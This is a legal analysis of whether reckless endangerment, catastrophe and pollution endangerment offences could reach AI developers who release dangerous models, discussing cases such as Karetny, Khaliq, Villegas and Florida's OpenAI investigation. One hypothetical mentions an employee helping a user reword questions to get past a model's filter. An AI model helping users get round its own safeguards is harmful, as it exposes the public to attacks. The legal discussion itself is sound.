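The Pennsylvania Supreme Court has also dealt with a disaster that the authorities prevented. In *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), Elmo Scatena and his two sons, who ran a service station in Pittston, had accepted $150, and later $200, a truckload to pour industrial waste down a borehole into an abandoned mine. In July 1979 the waste escaped into the Susquehanna River and covered it with an oil sheen from bank to bank for 35 miles, but state officials contained most of the pollution. Justice Larsen wrote for a majority of four that the officials' success did not affect the defendants' guilt. By the same reasoning, a company that had released a dangerous model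 could not defend itself by pointing out that the police had caught a would-be attacker in time.

The majority also held that prosecutors did not need expert testimony on exactly how toxic the waste was. Larsen compared the defendants to a driver who speeds a full school bus through a red light and happens to miss the other traffic. Justice Flaherty, writing for the three dissenters, objected that no evidence showed that even one fish had died, or what would have happened if the state had done nothing. He argued that a lighted match on a marble floor risks no catastrophe unless something nearby can burn.

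Flaherty's objection would be stronger in a case about an AI model. Jurors know what can happen when a bus runs a red light, but few know how much a particular model could help a novice make a pathogen. A prosecutor would be unwise to rely on *Scatena* and not call experts.

### The Philadelphia pier collapse

From 1994 to 2000, Eli Karetny and Michael Asbell leased Pier 34 on the Delaware River in Philadelphia, where they ran a nightclub and a banquet hall. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Eli Karetny*, Justice Castille (2005) sets out the prosecution's evidence that a contractor told them in 1995 that the pier "wants to fall over". According to that evidence, they decided that rebuilding it would cost too much, and in December 1995 they stopped paying for anyone to monitor it.

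On the morning of 18 May 2000, a marine construction specialist found that the pier had moved about eight inches in two days. He told the two men that it would probably collapse between eight and nine that evening. Karetny had employees cover the cracks with steel plates and a rug, and put large flowerpots on top. The club opened as usual, and at about eight o'clock part of the pier fell into the river, killing three women and injuring 43 other people.

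Prosecutors charged both men with manslaughter, reckless endangerment and risking a catastrophe, among other offences. The trial judge found enough evidence of recklessness but dismissed the catastrophe charge because he thought the men had not used any of the forces on the list. An intermediate court agreed, reasoning that they had merely failed to stop an old pier from collapsing.

The state supreme court restored the charge. Castille held that the means does not have to be on the list or be dangerous in itself, as long as it could cause a catastrophe. Here, the means were promoting the club, keeping it open, giving no warning and hiding the cracks. The court decided only that the evidence was strong enough for a trial, where the men could still argue that they had only failed to act.

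Although three people had died, Castille also explained that a person can be guilty of risking a catastrophe even if none occurs. Pennsylvania has a separate misdemeanor of failing to prevent a catastrophe, section 3303, which applies only if one happens. If a developer published a model's weights in good faith, discovered the danger a month later and did nothing, it would therefore be difficult to charge under either section until a catastrophe happened.

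### Whether a model is a covered means

If an attacker uses a model to break into the controls of a dam or chemical plant and causes a flood or a release of poison gas, he has used a means on Pennsylvania's list. A pathogen is not named on the list but is plainly a "harmful or destructive" substance. This helps a prosecutor charge the attacker, but the developer never used the flood, the gas or the pathogen. To convict the developer, the prosecutor would probably have to show that the model itself was the dangerous means.

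Software is not obviously a force or a substance, so her case would depend on the phrase "any other means". *Karetny* strengthens it considerably, because if running a nightclub on a failing pier can be a means of causing widespread injury, it is hard to see why running a dangerous model cannot be.

Another part of the Pennsylvania text helps her. The legislature included selling or providing permits to transport hazardous materials in violation of state law as an example of "any other means". A permit has no destructive force of its own, but it is dangerous because it allows someone else to do something dangerous, and the complaint about the model is the same.

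The company would reply with *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), the rule that general words at the end of a list cover only things that resemble the items before them. Fires, floods and poison gas physically injure people nearby, and a file of model weights does not. A comment by the Code's drafters, which Flaherty quoted in *Scatena*, supports the company by describing fire as the prototype of "forces which the ordinary man knows must be used with special caution". Most people probably do not yet think of AI models in that way.

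The company could also argue that legislatures can name a new danger when they want to cover it. New Jersey's legislators added hazardous waste and toxic pollutants to their list in 1979, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1981). Pennsylvania's example about permits can be read the same way, since legislators had less reason to mention permits if they thought the general words already covered them. However, both additions begin with "including", which suggests that they are examples of what the general words already covered rather than extensions of the offence.

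Karetny and Asbell also argued that the list should limit the general words, but they lost. Castille thought the language "could not be clearer". The sentence's structure supports him, because the list already has a general phrase for other forces and substances, and "any other means" would add nothing if it were limited to those too. A later court could still treat the pier as an easy case, since the list includes the collapse of a building, which is very similar to the collapse of a pier.

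The remaining defence is the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The pier's operators also relied on it, but the court rejected the argument because it saw no real doubt about the statute's meaning. Pennsylvania's courts have not been entirely consistent about how strictly to read criminal statutes. In *Hughes*, the supreme court said that judges should give them their fair meaning and read ambiguous ones to serve their purpose. A lower court insisted on a strict reading in the case about Mary Trowbridge's BB gun.

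The prosecutor has the better argument in Pennsylvania, although a judge might hesitate to apply a 1972 law about explosions and floods to a software company for the first time. Her argument would be much weaker in states that omitted the broadest general words. The list in the Maine Legislature's *Causing a catastrophe* ends with any "other such force or substance" that is dangerous to human life. Missouri's version, reproduced in the lawyer Combs's *Causing catastrophe* (2024), ends with any other "dangerous and difficult to confine force or substance". Published weights are difficult to confine, but they would still have to be a force or a substance. The Maine and Missouri offences also require an actual catastrophe.

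### Damage to computers and public services

Unlike reckless endangerment, the catastrophe offences cover widespread damage as well as injury, so a prosecutor does not always have to connect a cyberattack to physical injury or the risk of it. In Missouri, a catastrophe includes substantial damage to a vital public facility that seriously impairs its operation. A cyberattack that wrecked the facility's equipment could meet that definition.

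Pennsylvania's courts have not set a numerical threshold. In *Scatena*, exposing a populated area to the pollution of a major water source was enough, so an attack that disabled a city's water treatment would probably qualify. Stealing data from a hundred companies is more doubtful. The harm might be widespread and expensive, but a court would also have to find that it was the "extraordinary disaster" that *Hughes* requires.

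### Whether releasing a model "employs" it

Even if a model is a covered means, a Pennsylvania prosecutor must show that the company created the risk by employing it. In Simkins's case, the judges gave some weight to the fact that nobody had used the acetone, which sat in an at least partly closed container in the basement. A company could likewise argue that nobody has used a dangerous model that it has finished training but keeps switched off.

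A commercial launch looks much more like the nightclub. Castille doubted that ignoring the pier's condition was enough by itself to count as employment, but thought a jury could find employment in the advertising, the open doors and the hidden cracks. A company that launches a hosted model advertises it, accepts customers and runs it whenever they send a request. Someone who publishes weights does not run the model for its users, so "employment" describes publication less naturally. But publication is still a positive act that exposes other people to a risk, and Castille relied heavily on such acts.

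The company would point out that, unlike the pier's operators, it had hidden nothing. Developers often publish safety test results when they release a model, including worrying ones. The distinction is fair but limited, because a warning sign would have allowed customers to stay off the pier, whereas people cannot avoid an epidemic by reading a developer's safety report.

### How the penalties compare

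In Pennsylvania, risking a catastrophe is a third-degree felony punishable by up to seven years in prison, while recklessly endangering another person is a second-degree misdemeanor punishable by up to two. Hawaii also punishes the larger danger more severely, making reckless endangering a felony if the defendant uses "widely dangerous means", which the Hawaii State Legislature explains as means known to be capable of causing widespread damage to life and property. According to its commentary, a person who uses such means is substantially more dangerous to society than one who threatens only a few people.

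The Model Penal Code is more lenient, grading both risking a catastrophe and endangering a single person as misdemeanors. A state that copied both grades would therefore gain little from the catastrophe offence. New Jersey makes the reckless risk a fourth-degree crime, the lowest of its four degrees.

The difference in Pennsylvania matters mainly to the executives who approved the release, because a company cannot go to prison. A prosecutor there would probably charge both offences, as prosecutors did after the pier collapsed. If the judge ruled that software was not one of the means the catastrophe statute covers, the prosecutor would still have the misdemeanor charge.

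## Supplying a product that someone else may misuse

A model that can explain how to make a pathogen cannot infect anyone by itself. Someone has to ask for the instructions, follow them and release the pathogen, and that person freely chooses to commit a serious crime. Most of the AI harms people fear depend on a choice like this. The company in the prosecutor's case would therefore argue that the danger comes from the attacker. This is a powerful defense to a homicide charge but a weaker one to an endangerment charge.

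### Causing a death through another person's choice

In a homicide case, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant caused the death. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then England's highest court, quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction. The judges stressed that an autonomous person's free choice normally breaks the chain of causation, as Farmer (2009) explains in *"Practical, but nonetheless principled"?*, a note on a later Scottish decision.

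Farmer points out that only a fully informed and voluntary act has this effect. A child's act might not qualify, but the act of a terrorist who knows what he wants from a model certainly would. This rule therefore gives a supplier more protection from a homicide charge when the attacker's crime is more deliberate.

American law is similar. Moriarty describes a party in an apartment house where someone had hidden a loaded pistol under a sofa. A guest named Jason Welch tried to make it safe, but carried out the steps in the wrong order and fired through the floor, killing Kathryn Lally in the apartment below. Prosecutors charged Welch over her death, but not whoever had hidden the gun. In Moriarty's view, courts are likely to treat the second person's criminal carelessness as a superseding cause, which relieves the first person of responsibility for the harm. The person who hid the gun would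 have an even better defence if Welch had killed Lally deliberately.

Scottish judges have been less willing to excuse suppliers. In *MacAngus and Kane* (2009), one man had supplied ketamine to a group of friends and another had injected a woman with heroin at her request. Someone died in each case, and prosecutors charged both men with culpable homicide, the Scottish equivalent of manslaughter. The court held that a victim's own act does not necessarily break the chain of causation, and that courts can more readily hold a supplier responsible for what others do if the supplier was reckless. Farmer objects that causation then plays no real part, because responsibility depends entirely on whether the supplier was reckless.

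### Why endangerment is different

An endangerment charge does not require the prosecutor to prove that the defendant caused a death. The pistol under the sofa put people at risk as soon as it was within reach at a crowded party, before Welch touched it. Moriarty accepts that reckless endangerment could cover a person who carelessly gives someone else the means to do harm. He considers the offence inadequate, partly because its penalties are too low for a case in which somebody has died, but that objection does not apply when nobody has died.

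The other person's choice still matters, but mainly as part of the risk. A prosecutor has to show that someone was likely enough to misuse the product and that the defendant knew it. She can prove both with the kind of evidence she would use for a faulty brake, namely how often the problem occurs and what warnings the defendant received.

The company could also object on principle that people may do ordinary business without answering for their customers' crimes. Moriarty gives the standard example of a shopkeeper who sells sugar to a man he knows will use it to make illegal whiskey. Many people would not punish the shopkeeper. But the example concerns guilt for the customer's offence, and illegal whiskey is a fairly minor evil. It is much harder to defend selling a can of petrol to a man who has just said he will burn down his neighbour's house.

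It also matters who is in danger. In *Kennedy*, the man who died had chosen to inject the heroin, so respect for his choice was a reason not to blame the supplier. That reason does not apply to the victims of an epidemic, who have made no such choice.

### The glue-sniffing kits

In the early 1980s, Raja Abdul Khaliq and another Glasgow shopkeeper sold children glue with something to inhale it from, such as a plastic bag or a tin. The buyers were between eight and 15 years old, according to VanHofwegen's case brief, *Khaliq v. Her Majesty's Advocate*. No statute made the sales a crime, so prosecutors used the common law, the part of Scots law that judges have developed, to charge the men with recklessly supplying the kits, knowing the children would inhale the glue. The men argued that selling glue to children was not a crime and that a single judge could not make it one.

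The shopkeepers lost. Lord Emslie, Scotland's most senior judge, found ample legal authority that recklessly administering a dangerous substance was criminal. According to MDWiki's *Khaliq v HM Advocate*, the court saw no difference between giving a child such a substance and supplying it knowing that the child would probably abuse it. The children's decision to inhale the fumes was therefore no defence, and the shopkeepers each received three years in prison.

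In *Ulhaq v HM Advocate* (1991), a shopkeeper argued that his case differed from *Khaliq*, which involved children and purpose-made kits, because he had sold solvents in their ordinary form and to adults as well as children. The appeal court rejected this argument because he knew his customers were buying the products to inhale them. A shopkeeper could therefore commit a crime by selling a tin to a customer he knew would inhale the contents, even though selling an identical tin to a decorator would be lawful.

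At first it was less clear whether the prosecution had to prove an injury. Emslie's statement of the law referred to administering a substance "causing injury or death", although the charge against Khaliq concerned danger to the children's health and lives. *Quinn v Cunningham* (1956), an older case about a cyclist who hit a pedestrian, had treated danger as the more important element. The court held that recklessness followed by an injury was not enough, because the recklessness had to involve "a disregard of the safety of the public" (text from BAILII, a free database of British and Irish judgments). The appeal court partly overruled that decision in *HM Advocate v Harris* (1993), and now accepts either reckless conduct that causes injury or reckless conduct that endangers the public, so a prosecutor who proves danger does not also have to prove an injury.

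A later case shows that the number of people injured can make little difference to the sentence. Liston Pacitti sold "legal highs", new drugs that imitated banned ones, from shops in Arbroath and Montrose in 2013 and 2014, before Parliament outlawed the trade. He pleaded guilty to culpable and reckless conduct that injured one person and endangered the lives of ten others. Paul Brocklehurst, who ran the same kind of business in Perth, admitted supplying twelve people, eight of whom were injured. Carloway (2019), in *Liston Pacitti v HMA*, gave Pacitti the same sentence that Brocklehurst had received, three years and nine months. Pacitti had a criminal record, but he had also pleaded guilty earlier than Brocklehurst. The judges at Pacitti's first appeal had said that the essence of the conduct was the risk it posed to others.

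These cases are the closest that common-law courts have come to convicting a supplier for endangering people who chose to misuse a product. But they don't go as far as a prosecutor would need to convict someone for releasing a dangerous AI model before anyone is harmed. The children in Glasgow had inhaled the fumes and Pacitti's drugs had injured one person, so neither prosecution relied only on what a buyer might do next. In both cases, the people in danger were the customers themselves. A court would have to extend the reasoning to cover strangers whom a customer might attack, although strangers seem to deserve protection more than customers who knew roughly what they were buying.

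The offence is also rare. In 1997 a member of Parliament asked how many people had been convicted of supplying solvents for abuse, and a Scottish minister replied that over five years nobody had a charge proved with reckless supply of solvents as the main offence. He warned that prosecutors could have used the general charge of reckless conduct instead, so there may have been some cases (Hansard, 1997).

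England addressed the problem by statute. After the Glasgow trial, the Home Secretary told Parliament that Scottish common law was "more extensive in this respect than the English equivalent", according to Hansard's *solvent abuse*. Parliament then passed the Intoxicating Substances (Supply) Act 1985, which made it a crime to supply a substance to someone under 18 if the seller knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that the buyer was likely to inhale it to get intoxicated. The prosecution did not have to prove injury, or even that the buyer had opened the container. A legislature that wanted to cover AI suppliers could copy this design rather than wait for judges to extend an older crime.

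### A father's signature in Illinois

The best-known recent American plea of this kind concerned a gun licence. In December 2019, Robert Crimo Jr. sponsored his 19-year-old son's application for the card that Illinois requires gun owners to hold. Applicants under 21 needed a parent or guardian to sponsor them. A few months earlier, a relative had told the police that the son had threatened to "kill everyone", and officers had taken knives from the family home. On 4 July 2022, the son shot seven people dead at a parade in Highland Park.

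In November 2023 the father pleaded guilty to seven misdemeanor counts of reckless conduct, one for each person killed. He received 60 days in jail and two years of probation. Illinois defines the misdemeanor as recklessly doing something that causes bodily harm to another person or endangers their safety. Because endangerment is enough, the wording alone would have allowed a prosecutor to charge the father the day after he signed the form, before anyone was killed.

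Probably no prosecutor would have done so. Before the shooting, her evidence would have been a worrying family history and a lawful signature, and a jury might have believed that the son would never carry out his threats. The deaths later showed that he would. Because of the plea, no appeal court decided whether the son's choice, made two and a half years later, should have relieved his father of responsibility.

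The case does show that the form of the help can matter. Moriarty describes a young New York driver who had three speeding arrests in 21 months when he killed a cyclist. His parents could have cancelled his licence and had helped him buy and modify the car, but prosecutors did not charge them, probably because a legal duty to act was hard to establish. Crimo, by contrast, had taken a positive step by signing a document. An AI company that approves a user's application for a less restricted model is in a similar position. A company that merely fails to close an account would argue that it resembles the driver's parents, but it continues to answer the user's requests.

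### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The accused student's conversations with ChatGPT became public a year later. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* reports that in the hours before the shooting, he asked when the student union was busiest, how the country would react to a shooting at the university, and how many victims it usually takes to attract media attention. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation into OpenAI and later made it criminal. He said that if a person had been on the other side of the screen, the state would charge that person with homicide.

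His office has suggested that the company could be guilty as a principal. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who carries it out, as a legal commentary on Mondaq explains. Investigators subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, along with its policies on cooperating with the police and reporting possible crimes. The subpoena covers March 2024 to April 2026, from about a year before the shooting to about a year after it. Only the documents from before the shooting can show directly what the company knew at the time of the student's chats.

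Aiding is probably the hardest theory to prove. An accomplice normally has to want the crime to succeed, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted a shooting. The drafters of the Model Penal Code proposed covering some people who knowingly help a criminal without sharing his aim, but according to Moriarty, the members of the American Law Institute rejected the idea.

Just Security compares the federal prosecutions of Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution, and the delivery company FedEx. Backpage's staff edited the advertisements to hide what they were selling and coached customers on getting past the site's moderators. Juries convicted three of its officers, and two others pleaded guilty. Prosecutors accused FedEx of delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had treated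 the pharmacies like its other customers. ChatGPT looks much more like FedEx than Backpage because it answers the public at large.

Recklessness would be easier to prove than a wish to help. Legal experts told the news agency AFP that recklessness and negligence were the most plausible charges, and that these are often misdemeanors. In the agency's report, published by Prothom Alo as *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?*, the law professor Matthew Tokson says a convincing case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risk and did not take it seriously enough. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that after the shooting it found an account apparently belonging to the suspect and gave the information to the police. If nobody there had noticed him before, prosecutors would have to rely on what the company knew about dangerous users in general.

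Tokson also told AFP that the case is unusual because a product "did the act of the crime", whereas earlier corporate prosecutions, such as the one over Volkswagen's emissions cheating, involved choices by people. That contrast comes partly from focusing on the conversation. People at OpenAI decided what ChatGPT would refuse, which conversations staff would review and when to call the police, and a recklessness charge would concern those decisions.

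Florida has an offence that fits this approach. Section 784.05 of its statutes makes it a misdemeanor to expose another person to personal injury through "culpable negligence", even if no one is hurt, and a more serious misdemeanor to injure someone that way. Florida courts interpret culpable negligence as something close to recklessness. Uthmeier has publicly concentrated on homicide and aiding, which carry heavier penalties.

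By early October 2026, no criminal charge had been reported from the investigation. Uthmeier announced in September that he would seek new criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). He may doubt that existing law is adequate, though prosecutors often ask for more powers. His office has also sued OpenAI, and WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) reported a new filing in that civil case on 29 September.

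Even if OpenAI were convicted, the prosecutor in the pathogen case would learn little about her chances. A company can be guilty as an accomplice only if a user commits or attempts a crime. The shooting also gave Florida's investigators a particular user and conversation to examine. Without an attack, a prosecutor would have to choose among millions of conversations and prove that some were dangerous, although none had led to anything. An acquittal would not necessarily protect other developers. Jurors might acquit OpenAI of aiding because it did not want anyone to die, and an endangerment offence does not require that intent.

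### A company that knows who its dangerous users are

Suppose a company hosts a model, and its staff notice that one customer keeps asking it how to grow a pathogen and has written that he wants to kill people in his city. The model has given him several useful answers. An employee recommends closing the account, but a manager keeps it open because the customer pays for an expensive subscription.

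This is the stronger case for a prosecutor. As in *Ulhaq*, the supplier knows what a particular customer wants the product for. It cannot rely on other people's good uses of the model, since it could have refused this man and continued to serve everyone else. The prosecutor's case would be stronger still if someone outside the company had warned it. The Herald reported that another Glasgow shopkeeper, Mohammed Khalid, received 240 hours of community service for selling solvents to teenagers despite a police warning. In an American state with a general endangerment offence, the prosecutor would still have to prove that the customer could carry out an attack and that the manager realised it.

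The company's best defence would be that it could not be sure what the customer meant. People write novels, make jokes and express violent fantasies that they never act on, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will receive many such messages. If every alarming conversation could make it criminally liable, it would have a reason to close innocent people's accounts or to stop reviewing conversations. According to the commentary on Mondaq, courts have long been wary of duties that would force intermediaries to monitor everyone. That concern carries less weight once an employee has read the messages and reported them to a manager.

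The conduct could become aiding if the company did more for the man than for other customers. If an employee who knew his plans helped him reword his questions to get past the filter, the case would look like Backpage. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a jury that the employee wanted the attack to succeed, and might prefer the lesser charge.

### A company that publishes weights to everyone

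A company that publishes a model's weights usually knows nothing about the individuals who download them, but it can know a good deal about them as a group. Suppose that two million people download a model, and that one person in a million would try to use it for an attack. The expected number of attackers is two, and if people decide independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^2,000,000, or about 86 per cent. The company could therefore know that somebody is very likely to try to misuse the model without being able to suspect anyone in particular.

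A company can be reckless without knowing who will misuse its model, just as a person who fires into a crowd can be reckless without knowing who is in it. But the 86 per cent is the chance of an attempt, and most attempts might fail. The company can also argue that it published the model for the other 1,999,998 people, many of whom use it for research or ordinary work. The Glasgow shopkeepers had no comparable defence for the kits they sold to children for sniffing.

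*Khaliq* and *Ulhaq* are weaker precedents for the prosecutor here, because the sellers in both cases knew what their customers intended. The court in *MacAngus and Kane* also referred, in a passage Farmer quotes, to people "to whom he directs such recklessness", but a publisher doesn't direct its model at anyone in particular. The publisher is more like a wholesaler that sells solvents to every shop in the country, knowing that a few tins will reach children.

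The prosecutor could answer that the company released the model in a way that made it impossible to refuse anyone. When a wholesaler supplies a product, a shopkeeper can still refuse a suspicious buyer. If the company could have offered most of the same benefits through a hosted service, or by giving the weights only to researchers whose identities it had checked, then taking the extra risk added relatively little benefit. This argument is about whether the risk was justified, and a jury could reasonably reject it, since some research requires free access to the weights and identity checks shut out many honest users.

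What the company publishes alongside the weights could change the case considerably. A Glasgow jury could infer from the sale of glue with a bag that the seller expected the buyer to inhale it. A developer that removes a model's safeguards, trains it further on methods of attack and advertises it to criminals provides similar evidence of the use it expects, even if it never learns any customer's name.

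## Endangerment crimes in pollution and workplace safety law

Laws on hazardous waste, water, air and workplaces have long made it a crime for businesses to put people in danger, even if nobody gets hurt. One reason is that a company in these fields may know about a risk years before anyone falls ill. American pollution laws do not cover software, but they show how a legislature could write an endangerment offence for AI. British workplace safety law is so broad that it might already apply to some of what an AI laboratory does.

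### Knowing endangerment in American pollution law

Congress created an offence of "knowing endangerment" for hazardous waste in 1980. At first, prosecutors had to prove an "unjustifiable and inexcusable disregard for human life" or, for a longer sentence, "extreme indifference to human life". This requirement resembles the one in New York's felony of reckless endangerment, which is hard to apply to a company that took some precautions. In 1984 Congress removed both phrases and raised the maximum prison term from five years to 15.

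The current offence, in the U.S. Code's *Federal enforcement* provisions on hazardous waste, has three main elements. The defendant must knowingly handle hazardous waste, break another rule in doing so (for instance, by storing it without a permit), and know at the time that this puts another person in "imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury". Congress later added similar offences to the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act, and also added a negligent version to the Clean Air Act.

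| Offence | What the defendant must do | Does it depend on breaking another rule? | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste, knowing | Handle the waste, knowing that this puts someone in imminent danger | Yes, such as the rule requiring a permit | 15 years |
| Clean water, knowing | Break a rule or permit condition, knowing that this puts someone in imminent danger | Yes | 15 years |
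| Clean air, knowing | Release a listed pollutant, knowing that this puts someone in imminent danger | No, but complying with a permit or emissions standard is a defence | 15 years |
| Clean air, negligent | Negligently release a listed pollutant and negligently put someone in imminent danger | No, with the same exception | 1 year |

A company convicted of a knowing endangerment offence faces a fine of up to $1 million. For the clean air offence, the U.S. Code applies that maximum to each violation. A $1 million fine is small for a leading AI developer, so its executives would probably worry more about the prison terms for individuals.

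Unlike the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness, none of these offences requires the jury to decide whether the risk was justified. The hazardous waste law leaves justification to general defences that courts may develop. In practice, regulators largely decide in advance which pollution to tolerate, through permits and emissions standards. If Congress copied the endangerment offence for AI without permits or standards, a developer could lose one of its best arguments, that the model's benefits justify its risks.

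### Protex and its drum cleaners

Protex Industries bought used 55-gallon drums, cleaned and repainted them, and shipped its own products in them. Many of the drums had held toxic chemicals, and the company gave its workers very little protection. In *United States v. Protex Industries, Inc.* (1989), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the first conviction under the hazardous waste offence.

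The jury had convicted Protex of endangering three workers, with one count for each. A government expert testified that solvents had given two of them a disorder that affects personality and impulse control. He could not show that the third was ill, though he said that worker might have had the disorder and recovered. All three had a permanently higher risk of cancer.

The third count comes closest to punishing danger alone. Protex argued that a higher risk of some unspecified future cancer was too indefinite to qualify. The court relied on evidence that the workers had already suffered serious injury, so it never really answered this argument.

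The Tenth Circuit approved a fairly broad definition of imminent danger in Protex's case. The trial judge had told the jury that the phrase meant conditions that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious bodily injury" unless somebody remedied them. Protex wanted a stricter test because the statute refers to conduct that is "substantially certain" to cause danger. The court replied that these words describe the defendant's state of mind, so a defendant must be almost certain of creating a danger, even if that danger is not almost certain to injure anyone.

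Suppose an AI company's testers find that its filter lets through half of all requests for a dangerous recipe. The executives can then be practically certain that users can get the recipe, even if they don't know whether anyone will act on it. Under the approach in *Protex*, that knowledge could be enough, provided the jury thought deaths could reasonably be expected to follow.

Protex also complained that inspectors had taken soil samples in 1984 and 1985 and never sent it the results, though the law required them to. The court agreed that the government had acted improperly but held that this was no defence, since Protex had its own duty to comply. By analogy, a developer could not excuse a breach of safety rules by saying that a government institute had tested its model and failed to pass on the findings. The developer could still argue that it did not know about the danger, a kind of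 argument Protex conceded it was not making.

### Blood vials in the Hudson

On 26 May 1988, a class of eighth graders visiting a museum on Staten Island found glass vials of human blood on the beach below it. City workers collected about 70 of them. In September, a maintenance worker found more vials wedged into the rocks of a river wall at a New Jersey apartment complex. Ten of the vials authorities tested contained blood infected with hepatitis B, which can cause fatal liver disease.

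The vials came from Plaza Health Laboratories, a blood-testing business in Brooklyn. Its co-owner, Geronimo Villegas, lived at the apartment complex and admitted putting vials in the wall to make room for new samples at work. Nobody was injured, but in January 1991 a jury convicted him of two counts of knowing endangerment under the Clean Water Act and two counts of illegally discharging pollutants.

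In *United States v. Villegas* (1991), Judge Edward Korman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York set aside the endangerment verdicts. He accepted that Villegas knew about hepatitis and that some of the blood was infected. But he held that "imminent danger" means danger that is a highly probable consequence of the discharge, rather than just a foreseeable possibility of injury, and that the defendant must know it is highly probable.

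The evidence did not come close to this. The prosecution's own virologist said that someone who cut themselves on a broken, infected vial would very probably catch the disease, but that "the risk of this happening is low". Korman found it hard to see why Villegas should have considered the danger highly probable if an expert considered it remote. Prosecutors also had no evidence that Villegas understood the tides or knew that people walked on the rocks.

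On appeal, the Second Circuit attributed this ruling to a faulty jury instruction in *United States v. Plaza Health Laboratories, Inc.* (1993). But the reason Korman gave was that the evidence was insufficient. He had also come to think that his instruction was wrong, but cited that error only as a ground for a new trial if a higher court disagreed with him about the evidence.

Releasing a dangerous model can closely resemble leaving those vials in the river. The developer knows that the model is hazardous and will spread, but has no particular victim in mind, and harm requires an unlikely sequence of events. In the earlier example of a release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fatal attack, Korman's test would almost certainly lead to an acquittal, even if the attack would kill a thousand people. The *Protex* test is easier to meet, but a prosecutor would still struggle to persuade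 a jury that a 1 in 10,000 event "could reasonably be expected".

The prosecutor's best answer is that Korman left some doubt about what has to be probable. He required the danger to be probable in the main part of his opinion, but the death or injury itself in a footnote. The prosecutor could rely on the first version, because a developer that publishes a model with no working safeguards can be sure that it is creating some danger even if it thinks an attack is unlikely. But Korman required a high probability because he thought "imminent" had to add something to "danger", so he probably would not have accepted a remote risk merely because the defendant was certain that it existed.

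Villegas's appeal succeeded for a different reason. The Clean Water Act bans discharges from a "point source", which it defines with examples such as pipes, ditches and containers. The Second Circuit held that a human being is not a point source, and that Congress had not designed the law for "the random, individual polluter like Villegas". The ruling overturned his conviction for discharging pollutants, according to ELR's case summary, *United States v. Plaza Health Lab., Inc* (1993). The court therefore did not need to decide what imminent danger means.

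The appeal shows the risk of charging a regulatory crime for conduct that its drafters never considered. The judges agreed that blood in glass vials was a pollutant and that Villegas had put it in the river without a permit, but he still won the appeal. A prosecutor who argued that model weights were a pollutant would have a much harder time.

### How soon the harm must come

Making a pathogen with a model's help might take months, so a defendant would also dispute whether the danger was imminent. Korman relied on earlier cases to say that imminent danger does not have to be immediate. The US Supreme Court has since read the word more strictly in a civil case about hazardous waste, holding that an endangerment is imminent only if it "threatens to occur immediately" (Segall, Gates and Maguire 2018). In that case, a company wanted its land's former owners to pay for a clean-up it had already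 completed. A developer's lawyers would quote the definition even though the court's main point was that a danger that no longer exists cannot be imminent.

American workplace safety law defines imminent danger in a way that would suit AI better. *Imminent Danger*, from the federal workplace safety agency OSHA, quotes the statute, which covers a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before the agency's normal enforcement procedures could remove it. Whether a danger is imminent therefore depends partly on how quickly the authorities can act. A regulator could order a company to switch off a hosted model within hours, but no procedure can retrieve weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. A danger from published weights would thus count as imminent even if the first attack were a year away.

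This definition helps inspectors decide when they need emergency action, but it is not part of an endangerment crime. The main US federal crime for unsafe workplaces applies when an employer wilfully breaks a safety standard and an employee dies, which makes it a result crime.

### When the danger does not come from the breach

John Borowski owned a factory in Burlington, Massachusetts, that made mirrors for aerospace equipment. His employees emptied tanks of nickel solution and nitric acid into ordinary sinks that drained into the public sewer, often scooping the liquid out by hand. They suffered daily nosebleeds, burns, rashes and breathing problems. Borowski knew that the discharges broke federal limits and that the work was dangerous. A jury convicted him and his company of knowing endangerment under the Clean Water Act.

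In *U.S. v. Borowski* (1992), the First Circuit accepted all these facts but held that the offence did not apply. The statute punishes someone who breaks a water pollution rule and "thereby" endangers another person. Borowski's workers were in danger because they handled chemicals without proper equipment, and they would have faced the same danger if the plugs had stayed in the sinks and nothing had reached the sewer. The judges found "thereby" ambiguous, looked to the Act's purpose of protecting water, and gave the defendants the benefit of the doubt.

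The same problem could undermine an AI offence that depended on breaking another rule. Suppose a law required developers to publish a safety report, and made it a serious crime to break this rule while knowingly endangering people. If a company released a dangerous model without a report, it could argue, as Borowski did, that its breach endangered nobody, because the model would have been just as dangerous with one. A rule against releasing a model without particular safeguards would avoid this problem, because breaking it would itself create the danger.

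### Adapting the pollution offences to AI

An AI laboratory could not commit any of these crimes by releasing a model. The hazardous waste and clean water offences would be awkward to adapt to models because they depend on existing permits and rules. As of early October 2026, the United States had no federal licence for releasing a model, so Congress would have to create a legal duty before it could punish anyone for endangering people by breaching it.

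The Clean Air Act is a better template. Instead of a list of pollutants, a regulator would publish a list of dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Releasing a model with a listed capability would be a crime if the developer knew that the release put people in imminent danger. A developer that met a published standard for safeguards would be exempt. These rules would address much of Robinson's complaint about recklessness, that people cannot tell in advance which risks the law forbids.

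One weakness of a list is that it covers only dangers the regulator has already recognised, and AI models acquire new abilities much faster than factories acquire new pollutants. If a company discovered a new danger in its own tests, the law would not cover that danger until the regulator listed it, even though the company would already know more about the risk than anyone else.

Congress would also need to redefine the danger. If it copied the requirement of "imminent danger", the law would exclude most of the unlikely but enormous disasters that make people want it. Congress could instead require a substantial risk of mass casualties, which would let a jury consider the number of possible victims as well as the probability of harm.

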